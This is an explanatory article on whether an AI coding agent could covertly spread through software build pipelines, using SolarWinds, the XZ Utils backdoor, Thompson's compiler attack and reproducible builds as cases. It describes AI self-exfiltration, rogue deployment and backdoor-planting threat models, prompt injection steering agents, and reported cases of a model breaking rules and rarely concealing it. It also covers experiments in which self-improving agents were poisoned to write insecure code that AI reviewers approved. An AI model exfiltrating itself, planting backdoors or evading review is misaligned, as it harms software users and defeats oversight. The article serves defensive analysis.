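# Could an AI agent covertly spread through legitimate build and deployment pipelines?

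## What it would mean for an AI agent to spread through a build pipeline

A software supply chain is the people, services and borrowed code involved in getting a program from the developer who writes it to the machine that runs it. Much of this process is automatic, and attackers have exploited that for years by inserting harmful code at one point and letting the chain deliver it to everyone further along. More recently, AI models have begun to work inside the chain as coding agents, which read and change code, run commands and use development tools with little supervision. Whether such an agent could covertly use the chain to spread itself, or something it had made, depends on how the chain works and on what "spread" means.

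### One change on its way to a server

Suppose a small shop's invoices print the day and month in the wrong order because of a bug in a free invoicing library that the shop's website uses. A volunteer fixes the bug by editing two lines.

The volunteer starts in the repository, which holds the project's code and a record of every past change. Repository access means permission to read the code and to propose or make changes. Usually the volunteer edits a branch, a separate version that leaves the main one unchanged, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. The project trusts that the account's owner is the one using it, and that the service hosting the repository keeps the code as people submitted it. The hosting service can be compromised even if no account is. The specification of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a standard for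 grading how much trust a software build deserves) describes a case in which an attacker broke into the self-hosted code server of PHP, a programming language, and added two malicious changes.

Next, somebody else reads the two lines and approves them, so the project's safety now depends on that reviewer's attention. Some organisations also use an AI model to review code. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes both kinds of review. Staff review code before it enters shared codebases, and a second Claude model checks proposed changes for obvious vulnerabilities and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. Research code at Anthropic gets these checks less consistently than infrastructure code. A volunteer project may have far less review, since one person can be author, reviewer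 and publisher.

Approval starts the build pipeline, the automated steps that test source code and turn it into software ready for release. The pipeline produces an artifact, such as a package, a program or a container image (a program bundled with what it needs to run). The project trusts the build machine, the instructions the machine follows, and every dependency (outside software the project downloads and uses). In SLSA's terminology, a dependency is always a package, so it comes from someone else's build, with authors and reviewers the volunteer has never met.

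Build instructions often sit in the repository next to the code, so a person who can propose a change to the code can often propose a change to how the pipeline builds it. The pipeline may also hold passwords and access tokens. GitHub, a widely used repository host, warns that its automated workflows can reach sensitive secrets and asks reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define those workflows.

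Code signing then attaches a cryptographic signature to the artifact, showing which key holder approved it and that it has not changed since. Some projects also publish provenance, a signed record of which build system made the artifact, from which source and with which settings. Users have to trust whoever holds the key, which is often a machine. A valid signature on the invoicing library is no evidence that the date fix is correct or harmless.

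The signed package goes to a registry, a service that stores and distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The registry needs a way to control who may publish under the library's name, and everyone who downloads the library relies on that control. It can require a stored password or use trusted publishing, which lets a named build workflow publish with a short-lived identity token instead.

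Finally, the shop's own build downloads the new version of the library. Its deployment pipeline, the automated steps that put built software into service on real machines, then installs the result on the web server. The shop's owner may never have heard of the library, but the server now runs the volunteer's two lines with all the access it has, including to customers' addresses. Every other business that uses the library runs them too, and one person besides the volunteer looked at the change before it reached them.

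### Four outcomes that people run together

Talk of an AI system "escaping" or "spreading" can refer to any of four events, and a build pipeline suits them very unequally.

Self-exfiltration happens when an AI system moves its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) outside its developer's control without permission. In Anthropic's version of the scenario, the model then sets itself up on an outside server and buys or steals more computing power. Even if that part failed, the leak would matter because criminals could steal the weights from a poorly guarded machine.

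Self-replication is an AI system setting up another working copy of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as placing a complete, functional replica, including weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A model can replicate without exfiltrating its weights, for example by starting a second copy on its developer's own computers. If the weights are copied to an outsider's disk but never run, they have been exfiltrated, but the model has not replicated.

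*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An earlier Redwood Research essay, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, distinguished external deployments, where the model's weights leave the developer, from internal ones, where they stay. The external kind overlaps heavily with self-exfiltration. The internal kind needs separate treatment because an AI developer's own pipelines constantly start programs on the developer's machines. Anthropic describes an internal rogue deployment as a persistent instance of the model with reduced safeguards, and says it could be either a full instance with its own accelerator chips or just a client program with specially privileged access to the company's model service.

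Planted code differs from the other outcomes because it need not contain any part of the agent. In Anthropic's scenario, the code is a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, that later AI models would find fairly easily and people would not. The agent that writes it stays where it is and only its influence travels, so "spreading" is a loose word for this. But this outcome also requires the least from a build pipeline, because pipelines are designed to move code.

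Anthropic's first report of this type already listed code backdoors, self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment separately among its nine risk pathways, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces. Self-replication has no entry of its own. One practical reason to keep the four separate is that they need partly different defences. To guard against weight theft, Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes a large transfer slower and easier to detect. It relies more on code review to catch backdoors, though it also rates limits and monitoring on network traffic as a moderately effective additional defence. A rogue internal deployment might first show up as chips running work that nobody requested. Anthropic counts on its staff to notice such activity but rates this a weak safeguard.

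### What would actually travel

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three components in a full copy of an AI agent: the prompts, the weights and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. An agent could send all three or only some, and what the copy can do depends on which ones it sends.

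Weights are the largest part of an agent to copy. Anthropic describes its own as multi-terabyte, and a large model also needs expensive chips wherever it runs. Once the transfer is complete, however, the copy runs locally and doesn't depend on anyone else's service. Air and colleagues point out that a model which users reach only through its maker's online service cannot transfer its own weights. In their tests, the Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, so strictly speaking they replicated something other than themselves.

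A harness without weights is an ordinary program, of the kind packages routinely carry. It sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere and acts on the responses. It is far easier to move than a harness that carries the weights, but also far easier to stop, because it works only while some account has access to the model. The company hosting the model receives every request and can close the account.

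An agent could also spread something smaller, such as plain text instructions, perhaps with a password or token attached. Nothing runs unless another agent, already working there for other reasons, reads the text and obeys it. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a self-spreading prompt in 2024, and Air and colleagues treat this as a different threat from a model that copies itself. That seems right, because no part of the original model moves, and the model that acts on the text may come from a different company. Anthropic considered a similar case, in which a Claude session picks up harmful aims and tries to pass them to other sessions through pushed code or internal messages. It guessed that if a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, a person would probably come across it.

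Credentials and instructions are easier to carry through a pipeline than weights, but they depend more on a machine or model that somebody else controls. An incident in which credentials or instructions spread from project to project is therefore poor evidence that weights could do the same.

### "Legitimate" and "covert"

A pipeline is legitimate here when it works as its owners designed it. The account making the change has permission to make it, the reviewer approves, the build follows the recipe in the repository, the signature verifies and the registry accepts an authorised upload. An attacker who replaces the finished file on a download server has bypassed the pipeline. The more troubling possibility is that harmful code passes every check and arrives with the proper approvals and a valid signature.

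The SLSA specification distinguishes build integrity from source integrity. Build integrity means, roughly, that the artifact was built from the right source by the right recipe. Source integrity includes the requirement that the source "represents the intent of the producer". A machine can check build integrity, but checking this requirement means asking what people wanted, and review was the only step on the invoicing library's route to the shop where anyone did that.

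Spread is covert when nobody responsible for the pipeline knows what it is carrying, whether the agent concealed a change or made it openly and nobody looked. Anthropic's evidence from Mythos Preview mostly fits the second case. The model sometimes broke rules to get around a technical obstacle, usually openly. It was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. Anthropic thought that if the model ever inserted a vulnerability, the most likely cause would be a workaround for some unrelated task. That is reassuring about motive but less so about outcomes, because an unnoticed vulnerability in a widely used package can be exploited whatever the reason for it.

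### The outsider, the insider and the agent

Security teams have long planned for two kinds of attacker: outsiders, who must steal access, and insiders, who already have it. In SLSA's example of an outsider attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file, which users of the company Codecov then downloaded. In an insider attack, a contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap used their access to push a change that redirected funds to themselves. Defenders can try to detect a theft and revoke the stolen credential, but an insider's misuse at first looks like normal work.

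A coding agent resembles the insider, but how closely depends on the product and its settings. The Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers is at the restricted end, with tighter rules than most human contractors work under. GitHub describes a sandbox with a firewall, read-only access to the assigned repository, and permission to push changes only to branches with a reserved prefix. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that it cannot reach any other repository, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the person who requested a change cannot approve it.

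Assistants that run on a programmer's own computer are less restricted. Liu (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, describes tools that edit files, run commands and go online with the developer's own privileges. If the developer can publish a package from that machine, the assistant quite possibly can too. GitHub's Copilot agent is more restricted, but administrators can loosen its restrictions. By default, a person must approve GitHub's build workflows before they run on the agent's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators drop this step, explaining that waiting for approval slows down testing.

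An agent differs from a human insider in other ways too. An outsider can steer it without stealing anything. Liu's central point is that current assistants cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from an attacker's text in the files they read, so an agent with an insider's access can end up serving an outsider's aims. Agents also act faster. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) observes that an agent may write malicious code and execute it almost immediately, well before any reviewer sees a pull request. The agent can also bring in a bad dependency that somebody else wrote, including one whose earlier versions were fine.

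Security has never been strong against insiders. As of April 2026, Anthropic's protections for its model weights explicitly excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request access. Anthropic reports in the same document that Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in Anthropic's scenarios, and the company said it could not rule out any of them because of limited access alone. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that an earlier systematic review of supply-chain attacks covered human attackers but not agents that can modify a pipeline themselves. It lists checking an agent's proposed pipeline changes against declared security rules before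 they take effect as an open problem.

### Five questions to ask of any case

People carried out most of the well-documented attacks on build pipelines. How much we can learn from each one about a coding agent depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What access did the attacker use? The SushiSwap contractor needed only a repository account. Other attacks needed control of a build server or a publishing token.
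2. Does a coding agent ordinarily hold that access? Reading code, proposing changes and running commands in a development environment all count as ordinary. So do the developer's own logins, if the agent runs on the developer's machine. A signing key or administrative control of a build server does not.
3. Did anything copy itself? A single poisoned package can reach thousands of machines without replicating once. A worm, malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next without human help, behaves differently, and what it copies may be only a script and some stolen passwords.
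4. How did anyone find out? A check that did its job is better news than a stranger's lucky observation. The record also has a built-in bias, since every known case is one that somebody eventually noticed.
5. Which control addresses it, and was that control in force at the time? SLSA's authors think two-person review could have caught the SushiSwap change, and that provenance would have exposed the Codecov file as the product of an unexpected build. A defence that nobody had switched on leaves room for hope. If the defence was running and the attack passed through it anyway, then a coding agent with the same access might pass through it too.

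## SolarWinds and the case for rebuilding software independently

Many US federal agencies used Orion, SolarWinds' software for monitoring and managing networks. In 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid a backdoor in Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed as usual. The attackers added the backdoor during the build and left the code in the company's repository unchanged, so a reviewer reading that code would not have seen it. Building the same code elsewhere and comparing the results could have exposed the change.

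### From a practice run to 18,000 downloads

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites SolarWinds' chief executive in dating the break-in to as early as January 2019. About five months after the attack was discovered, the company still did not know how the intruders had got in. It thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, a guessed password or a deceived employee. The attackers had months to study how SolarWinds made its software.

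SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) reports that an Orion release from October 2019 contained changes that look like a test of whether the attackers could insert code into a build. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) calls this a dry run. Nobody noticed it, and in February 2020 the attackers began inserting the real backdoor.

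CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the attackers inserted the backdoor. A program ran in the background on the build server. When an Orion build began, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds confirmed that the attackers had not modified the source code repository.

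The backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, was now part of an ordinary Orion component. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the security company's first report on the attack, shows that the component carried SolarWinds' own signature, dated 24 March 2020. SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June, and customers' administrators downloaded them from its website, as they were supposed to. The attackers, still undetected, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June.

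Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company had an interest in a low figure, but it says that US government estimates are consistent with its own, and FireEye's chief executive also spoke of dozens of breached organisations. The smaller number mostly reflects which customers the attackers wanted to spy on, since the one compromised build had given them a possible way into many more.

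FireEye found the backdoor because it was a victim too. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two congressional committees that an alert in late November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye followed it up and learned that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff then worked on the intrusion. After exhausting nearly every other lead on how the attackers got in, they took apart the company's copy of the SolarWinds software and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

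SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases from before the discovery that may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the backdoor. No check on the build raised an alarm either, so the malicious updates circulated for about nine months until a check on a user's login exposed them.

SolarWinds is an imperfect model for what a coding agent might do. The attackers needed control of a build server, which a coding agent doesn't ordinarily have, although an agent that maintains build machines might. SUNBURST also reached each customer through the update system rather than by copying itself from one customer to another.

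### What the signature proved

To sign a file, a publisher first computes its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's entire contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The publisher's software then uses a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this private key produced this signature for exactly this file.

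That check is useful. Had the attackers broken into SolarWinds' download site and replaced an update with their own, it would have failed.

But the attackers tampered with Orion before the company signed it, so the signature was genuine and covered the backdoor along with everything else in the file. Customers who checked the signature more carefully would still have found it valid. Storing the signing key more securely would not have helped either, because the attackers did not need to steal it if the normal release process would sign their modified code.

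Customers needed to know whether the file they had downloaded was built from the code in SolarWinds' repository. A signature cannot show this, because signing happens after the file is built.

### Three builders, one of them wrong

A build is reproducible if building the same source in the same specified environment always gives a bit-for-bit identical artifact. Other people can then check that an artifact matches its source by repeating the build.

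The project first has to fix the exact version of the source, of the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) and of every dependency, plus all the settings. It also has to remove accidental variation, such as a build that records the time at which it ran. The causes of this variation can be obscure. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice and publishes monthly reports on it, describes a beta version of the desktop program GNOME Clocks that had stopped being reproducible because the build generated sound files whose serial numbers and checksums differed between builds. A developer fixed the problem by switching to another tool for making the sound files. To find such differences, developers can use diffoscope, a program that compares two artifacts in depth and shows where they differ.

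Next, someone else runs the build from the same inputs on a separate machine. The machines should have as little in common as possible, including administrators and passwords, because a single break-in could otherwise corrupt both. Finally, everyone publishes the hash of their build's output.

Suppose three parties build version 2.4 of the invoicing library whose date bug the volunteer fixed. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

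| Builder | Hash of the resulting package |
|---|---|
| The project's own build server, which made the published package | c81e… |
| A Linux distribution | 5f0a… |
| A university laboratory | 5f0a… |

Only the published package differs from the others. This alone doesn't prove an attack, because the project's server may have had a slightly newer compiler, so someone compares the published package with a rebuilt one in detail. If they differ only in a stray timestamp, the project has a bug to fix. If the published package contains a function that appears nowhere in the source, the project should withdraw it and treat the build server as compromised.

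Letting the majority decide would be a mistake, because an attacker who controlled the distribution's machine and the university's would make the project's honest package look wrong. Even then, the one honest builder's hash would differ from the others, which would give someone a reason to investigate. To stay hidden, an attacker has to corrupt every builder so that they all produce the same file.

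If three builders each have a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, and those chances are independent, the probability that all three are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chances are not independent if the builders rent machines from one hosting company or all downloaded the same compiler, because a single compromise could then affect all three.

A second build of Orion on a clean machine would probably have exposed SUNBURST. No program on that machine would have been swapping the source file, so the output would have lacked the backdoor and its hash would have differed. But Orion's build would have had to be reproducible already, because otherwise the mismatch could have had a harmless cause. Customers also couldn't have run the check themselves because Orion's source code was proprietary, so SolarWinds would have had to run it or give the source to someone who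 could.

Researchers are also working on ways to check a build without repeating it. In a paper that Reproducible Builds summarises, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology run the compiler inside a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof along with the finished program. The proof shows that the claimed compiler processed the claimed source. Outsiders would no longer have to do the difficult work of recreating somebody else's build environment, but they would still have to trust the compiler.

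### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why trusting the compiler is a problem. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, relies on the fact that compilers are programs too, and that developers commonly compile each new version of a compiler with the existing one.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) summarises the attack. Thompson imagined two modifications to a compiler. The first inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler compiles a chosen target, such as the program that handles logins. The second reinserts both modifications whenever the compiler compiles its own source code. Once the attacker has a poisoned executable, they can delete both modifications from the compiler's source code, and anyone who compiles the clean source with that executable will still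 get another poisoned one.

A reviewer could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing, because the malicious part survives only in machine code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

If all three builders use a copy of the same poisoned compiler, each one gets the same backdoored package and the hashes match. Because they share a compiler, their builds aren't independent checks, even if their machines are on different continents.

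### Wheeler's answer

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a test for such a compiler and called it diverse double-compiling. The test uses a second compiler, ideally one that unrelated people wrote.

Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code, and T the second compiler. T(S) is the program that results when T compiles S. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with A, the test goes as follows.

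1. Compile S with T. The result, B = T(S), is a new executable of the suspect compiler.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C = B(S).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B's machine code will differ from A's, because T translates source code in its own way. But B should behave like an untampered A, since both are translations of the same source. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so B(S) should equal A(S). An untampered A is itself the result of compiling S with A, so A(S) = A, and therefore C = A.

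Now suppose A is poisoned. Compiling S with A still produces A, because Thompson's second modification makes the compiler reproduce itself, so a test that uses only A will never reveal the hidden code. C was built from S starting with T, and neither contained the hidden code, so C is clean and doesn't match A.

The argument rests on several assumptions. T must compile S correctly. It can have flaws, even backdoors, as long as no backdoor affects the compilation of S in the same way as A's. S must really be the source of A, and the tester must know which settings and supporting files the original developers used. The compiler must be deterministic, giving the same output each time from the same input, so the test depends on reproducible builds. The machine that runs the test, including the tool that compares the files, must not be compromised. If any of these assumptions fails, a mismatch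 may have an innocent cause or a match may prove nothing.

A match shows only that A corresponds to S. If somebody wrote a backdoor into S openly, A and C will both contain it and will still match.

Finding a suitable T can be difficult. A master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau proposes starting from the Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Huberdeau wrote a C compiler called pnut that can build itself from human-readable source code using any shell that follows the POSIX standard. Because many different shells exist, an attacker would have trouble tampering with all of them in advance.

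### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In a study published in September 2026, Roesner and Kohno examined whether Thompson's idea applies to self-modifying coding agents. They point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes much of the code for its own later versions, though people review that code.

They tested three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each one attempts a benchmark, a set of automatically scored programming tasks, and uses the results to propose and make a change to its own tools or instructions. It repeats this over several generations, mostly building on the versions that score well. The underlying AI model stays the same and only the harness changes.

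In the attack scenario, the agent starts out clean, and the attacker controls only the benchmark, not the agent or its model. Roesner and Kohno built a benchmark whose tasks rewarded skipping the check that a website is the one it appears to be, a common insecure habit that lets an eavesdropper impersonate the site. They then ran the evolved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks that did not call for skipping the check.

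The attack worked on both SICA and Hyperagents without any changes to their instructions. In every successful run, the final agent wrote the insecure code in 30 out of 30 attempts, including when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents evolved on a clean version of the same benchmark never wrote it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was more resistant. Its standard instructions ask for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and the researchers never saw it build the kind of tool they wanted under those instructions. They had to rewrite them, which a real attacker in their scenario couldn't do. After that, agents running on Qwen3.5-397B wrote insecure code in all 60 attempts. Those running on gpt-oss-120b created insecure tools but never used them on the ordinary tasks. Sonnet 4.5, which had not resisted in the other two systems, wrote tools here that were safe by default. Roesner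 and Kohno think the system's resistance was accidental, because its developers wanted to prevent overfitting and were not thinking about security.

The kind of flaw also mattered. Trying to make agents write a deliberate backdoor mostly failed, because the models tended to treat the backdoor as a quirk of the practice tasks. Another familiar bad habit, skipping the check on a digital signature, did carry over, but the number of insecure attempts ranged from 15 to 43 out of 48, depending on the system.

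The closest parallel with Thompson is that the flaw persisted after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark. They took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving with that benchmark, and all three still wrote insecure code at least 28 times out of 30. A general security benchmark barely helped, even with a relevant task added. Only a benchmark designed around this exact flaw made a large difference, reducing the insecure results to 8 out of 30 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to none for the other two, though only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction.

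Review by other AI models did little to stop insecure changes. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers, which examines every proposed change, let the insecure instructions through. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer dedicated solely to security, it approved the insecure change in one generation and rejected it in the next.

These experiments are small, with one or two runs for each combination of system and model, and the parallel with Thompson is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Thompson's backdoor disappears from the source code, but the contamination here sits in the agent's harness as readable text or ordinary code. That makes a self-improving agent easier to inspect than a poisoned compiler, and Roesner and Kohno say conventional code analysis would easily catch the contamination. It also passed only from one version of an agent to the next, not to other people's machines.

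In another respect it is harder. Wheeler's test works because a compiler should produce one exact output, but two runs of a self-modifying agent with the same model and benchmark can produce different tools and instructions, all of them legitimate. Rebuilding the agent and comparing hashes would therefore give an uninformative mismatch almost every time.

### How much software people can rebuild now

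For conventional software, by contrast, rebuilding has become fairly routine in some places. Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, now enforces it. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since 9 May Debian's software has kept new packages out of "testing", the branch that will become the next release, if an independent rebuild cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make packages already in testing unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* overstates this a little, as Gevers wrote in a follow-up that the team recognises there will be exceptions.

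The rule is realistic because most packages can already be reproduced. A status page from Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages, or 95.4% of the upcoming release for ordinary PCs, as reproducible. Another 3.3% fail the test, and most of the rest do not build or have some other problem. These figures come from the project's own test builds, so they show that a package can be reproduced, not that the file Debian distributes matches its source. To check the distributed files, the project created reproduce.debian.net, which tries to recreate the packages Debian has published. Debian's new rule relies on this service.

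The software behind it, rebuilderd, can also monitor other Linux distributions. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* reports results from the distribution's own rebuilder, which had reproduced 88.2% of packages in early 2025 or earlier. NixOS, which builds packages from unusually precise descriptions of their inputs, has reproduced more than 90% of over 80,000 packages. openSUSE has added a reproducibility check to its build service, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). Reproducible builds had also become an official goal for SUSE's enterprise product, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2025 report.

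Some of these rebuilders are more independent than others. A distribution that checks its own packages can catch an attacker who has compromised one build machine, but perhaps not one who has compromised the distribution's administrators. Outside organisations offer a stronger check. Google launched OSS Rebuild in 2025, and Google and Oracle each build Java packages separately. Someone still has to check that everyone started from the same source. Jens Dietrich and Behnaz Hassanshahi examined this for the Java packages by comparing the source code published with the originals to the source code used for Google's and Oracle's versions.

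Reproducible builds are much rarer outside the Linux distributions. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a recipe for a container image. Only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes. Changing the build configuration raised this by 18.6 percentage points, but nearly four in five were still unreproducible. Containers are a common way to put software on servers, so for many deployment pipelines, a mismatch between two builds is currently weak evidence of tampering.

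Software also becomes harder to reproduce as it ages. In a study described in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from the F-Droid catalogue, all of which F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds matched the originals, so roughly 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. Investigators often need to examine old versions. FireEye, for example, took apart its copy of Orion about nine months after the first malicious updates. If a dependency is no longer online by then, investigators can't repeat the build.

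SolarWinds itself adopted a private form of independent rebuilding. In an update published about five months after the discovery, the company said that it now built its software in three separate environments, with changing build systems and separate user credentials, and compared the results. An attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way, and access to one would give no access to the others. This would have made the 2020 attack considerably harder. But SolarWinds runs all three environments, so customers have to take its word for the outcome, whereas a Debian user who doubts a package can download the source and try to rebuild it.

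### When every builder agrees on bad code

If the invoicing library's build server is clean but somebody has got a malicious line of code into the repository, independent rebuilding won't detect it. The project builds and publishes version 2.5, and the distribution and the university fetch the same source, follow the same steps and get the same hash. The package corresponds to its source, but it is malicious, as releases of the compression library XZ Utils were in 2024.

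The same applies to everything else the builders hold fixed. A poisoned dependency goes into all three packages, because a reproducible build requires everyone to use the same version. If the malicious change is in build instructions stored in the repository, every rebuilder will follow them. SolarWinds' three environments have this limitation too, assuming they all take their code from one repository.

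A coding agent with repository access works on the source code, before any build begins. If reviewers approve a harmful change from the agent, every independent rebuild will reproduce it, so comparing the builds won't reveal it. Independent rebuilding defends against an agent that alters the output on a build machine, but most coding agents lack the access to do that.

Independent rebuilding removes one good way to hide harmful code. In 2020 the altered Orion file existed on the build server only while a build was running, and the repository never contained it. If independent parties rebuild every release, a change made this way produces a mismatch between their copies and the published one. To avoid that mismatch, an attacker has to put the harmful code into the source, a dependency or the build instructions. Any change to the repository is recorded there with an account name and a date,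 which people can check later.

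## The XZ Utils backdoor and the limits of code review

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and nearly every Linux distribution includes it. In February and March 2024 one of its two maintainers published releases that contained a backdoor. The SolarWinds attackers had to take over a build server, but this maintainer already had permission to change the code and publish releases. A project's main defense against a malicious maintainer is other people reading the changes.

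### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists more patches that followed, which look fine even in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

That spring two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized and suggested that he hand the project over. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

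The attacker probably invented both Kumar and Ens. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. But *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) looked for direct links between the attacker and other suspicious accounts and found none.

At the end of December 2022 Jia Tan began merging changes without Collin, and by March 2023 was also building and publishing releases. Przymus and Durieux reconstructed this period from 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing list messages. Jia Tan mostly contributed documentation and translations, but also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. In about two and a half years, Jia Tan made only eight commits that contained malicious code, all in 2024.

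The first backdoored release, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024. Within two weeks, a memory-error checker was reporting problems with it on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor. On 25 March, someone using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian did so two days later. The same name, otherwise unknown online, had appeared in June 2023 on a change to XZ that the backdoor later relied on.

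### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was using Debian's development version. Over several weeks he noticed that logins through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine, were using a lot of processing power. A failed login attempt now took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, he reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He first suspected Debian's own package, but traced the delay to XZ. He told Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, adding that he was not a security researcher.

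The backdoor could have let its owner into affected machines without a normal login. It had reached several distributions, but mostly their test versions. Debian's advisory *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024) reports compromised packages in the testing, unstable and experimental branches, but none known in a stable release. Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024) lists Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40, though Red Hat believed the malicious code had not taken effect in the Fedora 40 builds. No version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's main commercial product, contained the code. RH-ISAC's *Red Hat Warns of Urgent XZ Tools Vulnerability, Impacts Major Linux Distros* (2024) adds Kali Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed.

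The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told users to go back to an older version of XZ Utils (*Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*, 2024). Debian stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines, in case the backdoor had reached them. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

Freund found the backdoor just under five weeks after the first malicious release, compared with about nine months for SUNBURST. This was mostly luck. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* describes the discovery as pretty much accidental, and puts it only weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have included the backdoor in their main products. The attack might have failed even if Freund had not found it, because on 5 March the developers of systemd, which connected XZ to the login server on these distributions, had merged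 a change that removed the connection from future versions. They had been planning the change for unrelated reasons.

### The archive and the repository

Open-source projects often publish each release as an archive, a compressed file of source code that a maintainer prepares. Many Linux distributions build from this archive, not from the repository. The two normally differ a little because the tools that prepare the archive add generated files.

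The part of the XZ backdoor that activated it was in the project's release archives but not in its repository. The rest of the malicious material was in the repository, but Collin explains on the project's page about the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), that it was harmless without that part. A reviewer could therefore have read every change in the repository without seeing what activated the backdoor.

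Neither of the earlier defences covers this gap. Jia Tan made and signed the archives with the project's authorisation, so the signatures were valid. Reproducible builds would not have helped if every rebuilder had started from the same archive. Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attack was "super challenging" because it came from the person authorised to publish.

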